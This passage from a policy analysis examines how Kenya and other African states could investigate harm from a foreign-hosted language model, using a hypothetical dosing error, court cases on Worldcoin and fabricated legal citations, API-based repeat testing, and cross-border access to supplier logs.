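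The Katiba Institute and others also went to court. In May 2025 the High Court ruled that Worldcoin had collected Kenyans' biometric data unlawfully, partly because it had offered people cryptocurrency in return for their consent. The court ordered the company to delete the data within seven days, under the data protection commissioner's supervision.

Worldcoin's equipment and the people it scanned were in Kenya, so investigators could establish how it collected the data without seeing its servers. Checking the deletion was harder, because a regulator in Nairobi can ask for proof that a company has erased its copies abroad but can't search every server.

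No African authority is known to have published an investigation of an injury caused by a hosted language model. The closest examples involve invented legal cases. In January 2025 a high court judge in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, found that only two of the nine cases lawyers had cited seemed to exist. The judge suspected that the lawyers had used an AI tool, asked ChatGPT about one of the missing cases, and got the wrong answer that it was real. The judge referred the matter to the body that regulates lawyers.

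Investigating the false citations required no help from OpenAI because they were in the court file, anyone could look for the cases, and South African lawyers were responsible for checking them. The dosing case would be almost as simple to investigate if the nurse had printed the answer and Kenyan rules required a clinician to check it.

### What outsiders can test

An investigator with API access can put the nurse's question to the same model thousands of times. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of seeing at least one in 3,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Those attempts would cost about $27 at the earlier estimate of 0.9 cents an exchange for a large hosted model.

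If the model gave a fatal dose in 40% of the attempts, the nurse's account would be easy to believe. If it never did so in 3,000 attempts, a typing error or a fault in the app would become more likely. Even then, the true rate could be as high as about 0.1%, which would mean up to 200 dangerous answers a year if clinics asked 200,000 such questions.

The test works only if the investigator has the original model version, settings and system instructions, as well as any documents the app added to the question. The supplier may have changed a safety filter without changing the model's name, or retired the version. During the June 2026 suspension, nobody outside Anthropic could have repeated a test on Fable 5.

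| Question | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Can the model make this mistake, and how often? | API access to the same version |
| Did it make the mistake on 1 March? | The conversation log |
| How many other patients did it affect? | Logs from all the apps that use the model |
| Did the supplier know? | Internal test results, complaints and staff testimony |
| Does the model have a hidden fault that ordinary questions don't reveal? | Often its parameters, and specialists who can study them |

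With an open-weight model, the investigator could also study the parameters. But most dosing errors would show up in the model's answers to ordinary questions, so the logs would usually be more useful.

Segun and colleagues argue that a lack of compute makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests of the most advanced models. This is probably true when a test has a model work on a task for hours, or when a laboratory has to run a large open-weight model itself. Lack of compute is much less of an obstacle to checking doses over an API, because the model runs on the supplier's machines. People who can write a good test in Swahili and recognise a dangerous answer are harder to find than the compute for these checks.

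Their survey data suggests that few governments have started. Of 41 African countries, 11 showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Kenya was the only one with evidence of government rules, government action and work by other organisations. It was also the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, although it had no institute of its own.

Membership has given Kenya some practical experience. In 2025 the network published a joint test of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili. Kenya helped with a method that its health authorities could adapt to dosing questions. The network's members share testing methods, but they have no power to make a supplier hand over a patient's conversation.

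Segun and colleagues propose an African AI safety institute, which would test models and advise regulators. They also want:

- a policy approach based on the human rights of the people most at risk
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum, which would track incidents and negotiate with suppliers.

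The institute would help most in the dosing case, especially if neighbouring countries could borrow its staff. But the plan doesn't specifically propose requiring suppliers to keep logs, report serious incidents or answer a regulator's questions. Without those requirements, the institute could show that a model makes a mistake but might not be able to identify the people harmed.

### Whether richer states do better

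Rich countries also struggle to get evidence from AI companies. In February 2026, after a school shooting in British Columbia, Canadians learned that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police. Canada has no CLOUD Act agreement in force, and Balsillie Papers urges it to suspend talks on one until it can get better safeguards. Even in the United States, newspapers that sued OpenAI for copyright infringement spent months fighting for access to its logs.

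But a Kenyan court would struggle to enforce the kind of orders those newspapers won. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would normally have deleted, and the order lasted until September. The court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI objected but had to comply because its business is in the United States.

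Canada is also better placed to investigate than Kenya, although it too depends on American models. It has a legal assistance treaty with the United States, and after the shooting its AI minister summoned OpenAI's staff to Ottawa for an explanation. A Kenyan minister could summon them too, but OpenAI would risk less by refusing.

Poor record-keeping, untrained police and slow courts would hamper an investigation even if the model ran in Nairobi. Nigeria's regulator took 38 months to investigate Meta, and no supplier's ordinary logs would last that long. Dependence on a foreign supplier also means that the records and witnesses are abroad, where the local courts can order the supplier to cooperate but the country where the patient died can only request it.

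Kenya and Rwanda could use their existing agreements with Anthropic to ask for further terms, such as freezing records within a day of a regulator's request, keeping retired versions available for testing, and naming someone who must answer questions. In the dosing case, these terms would help only if the family complained before 31 March, so Kenya would still need the developer to keep its own copy of the records.
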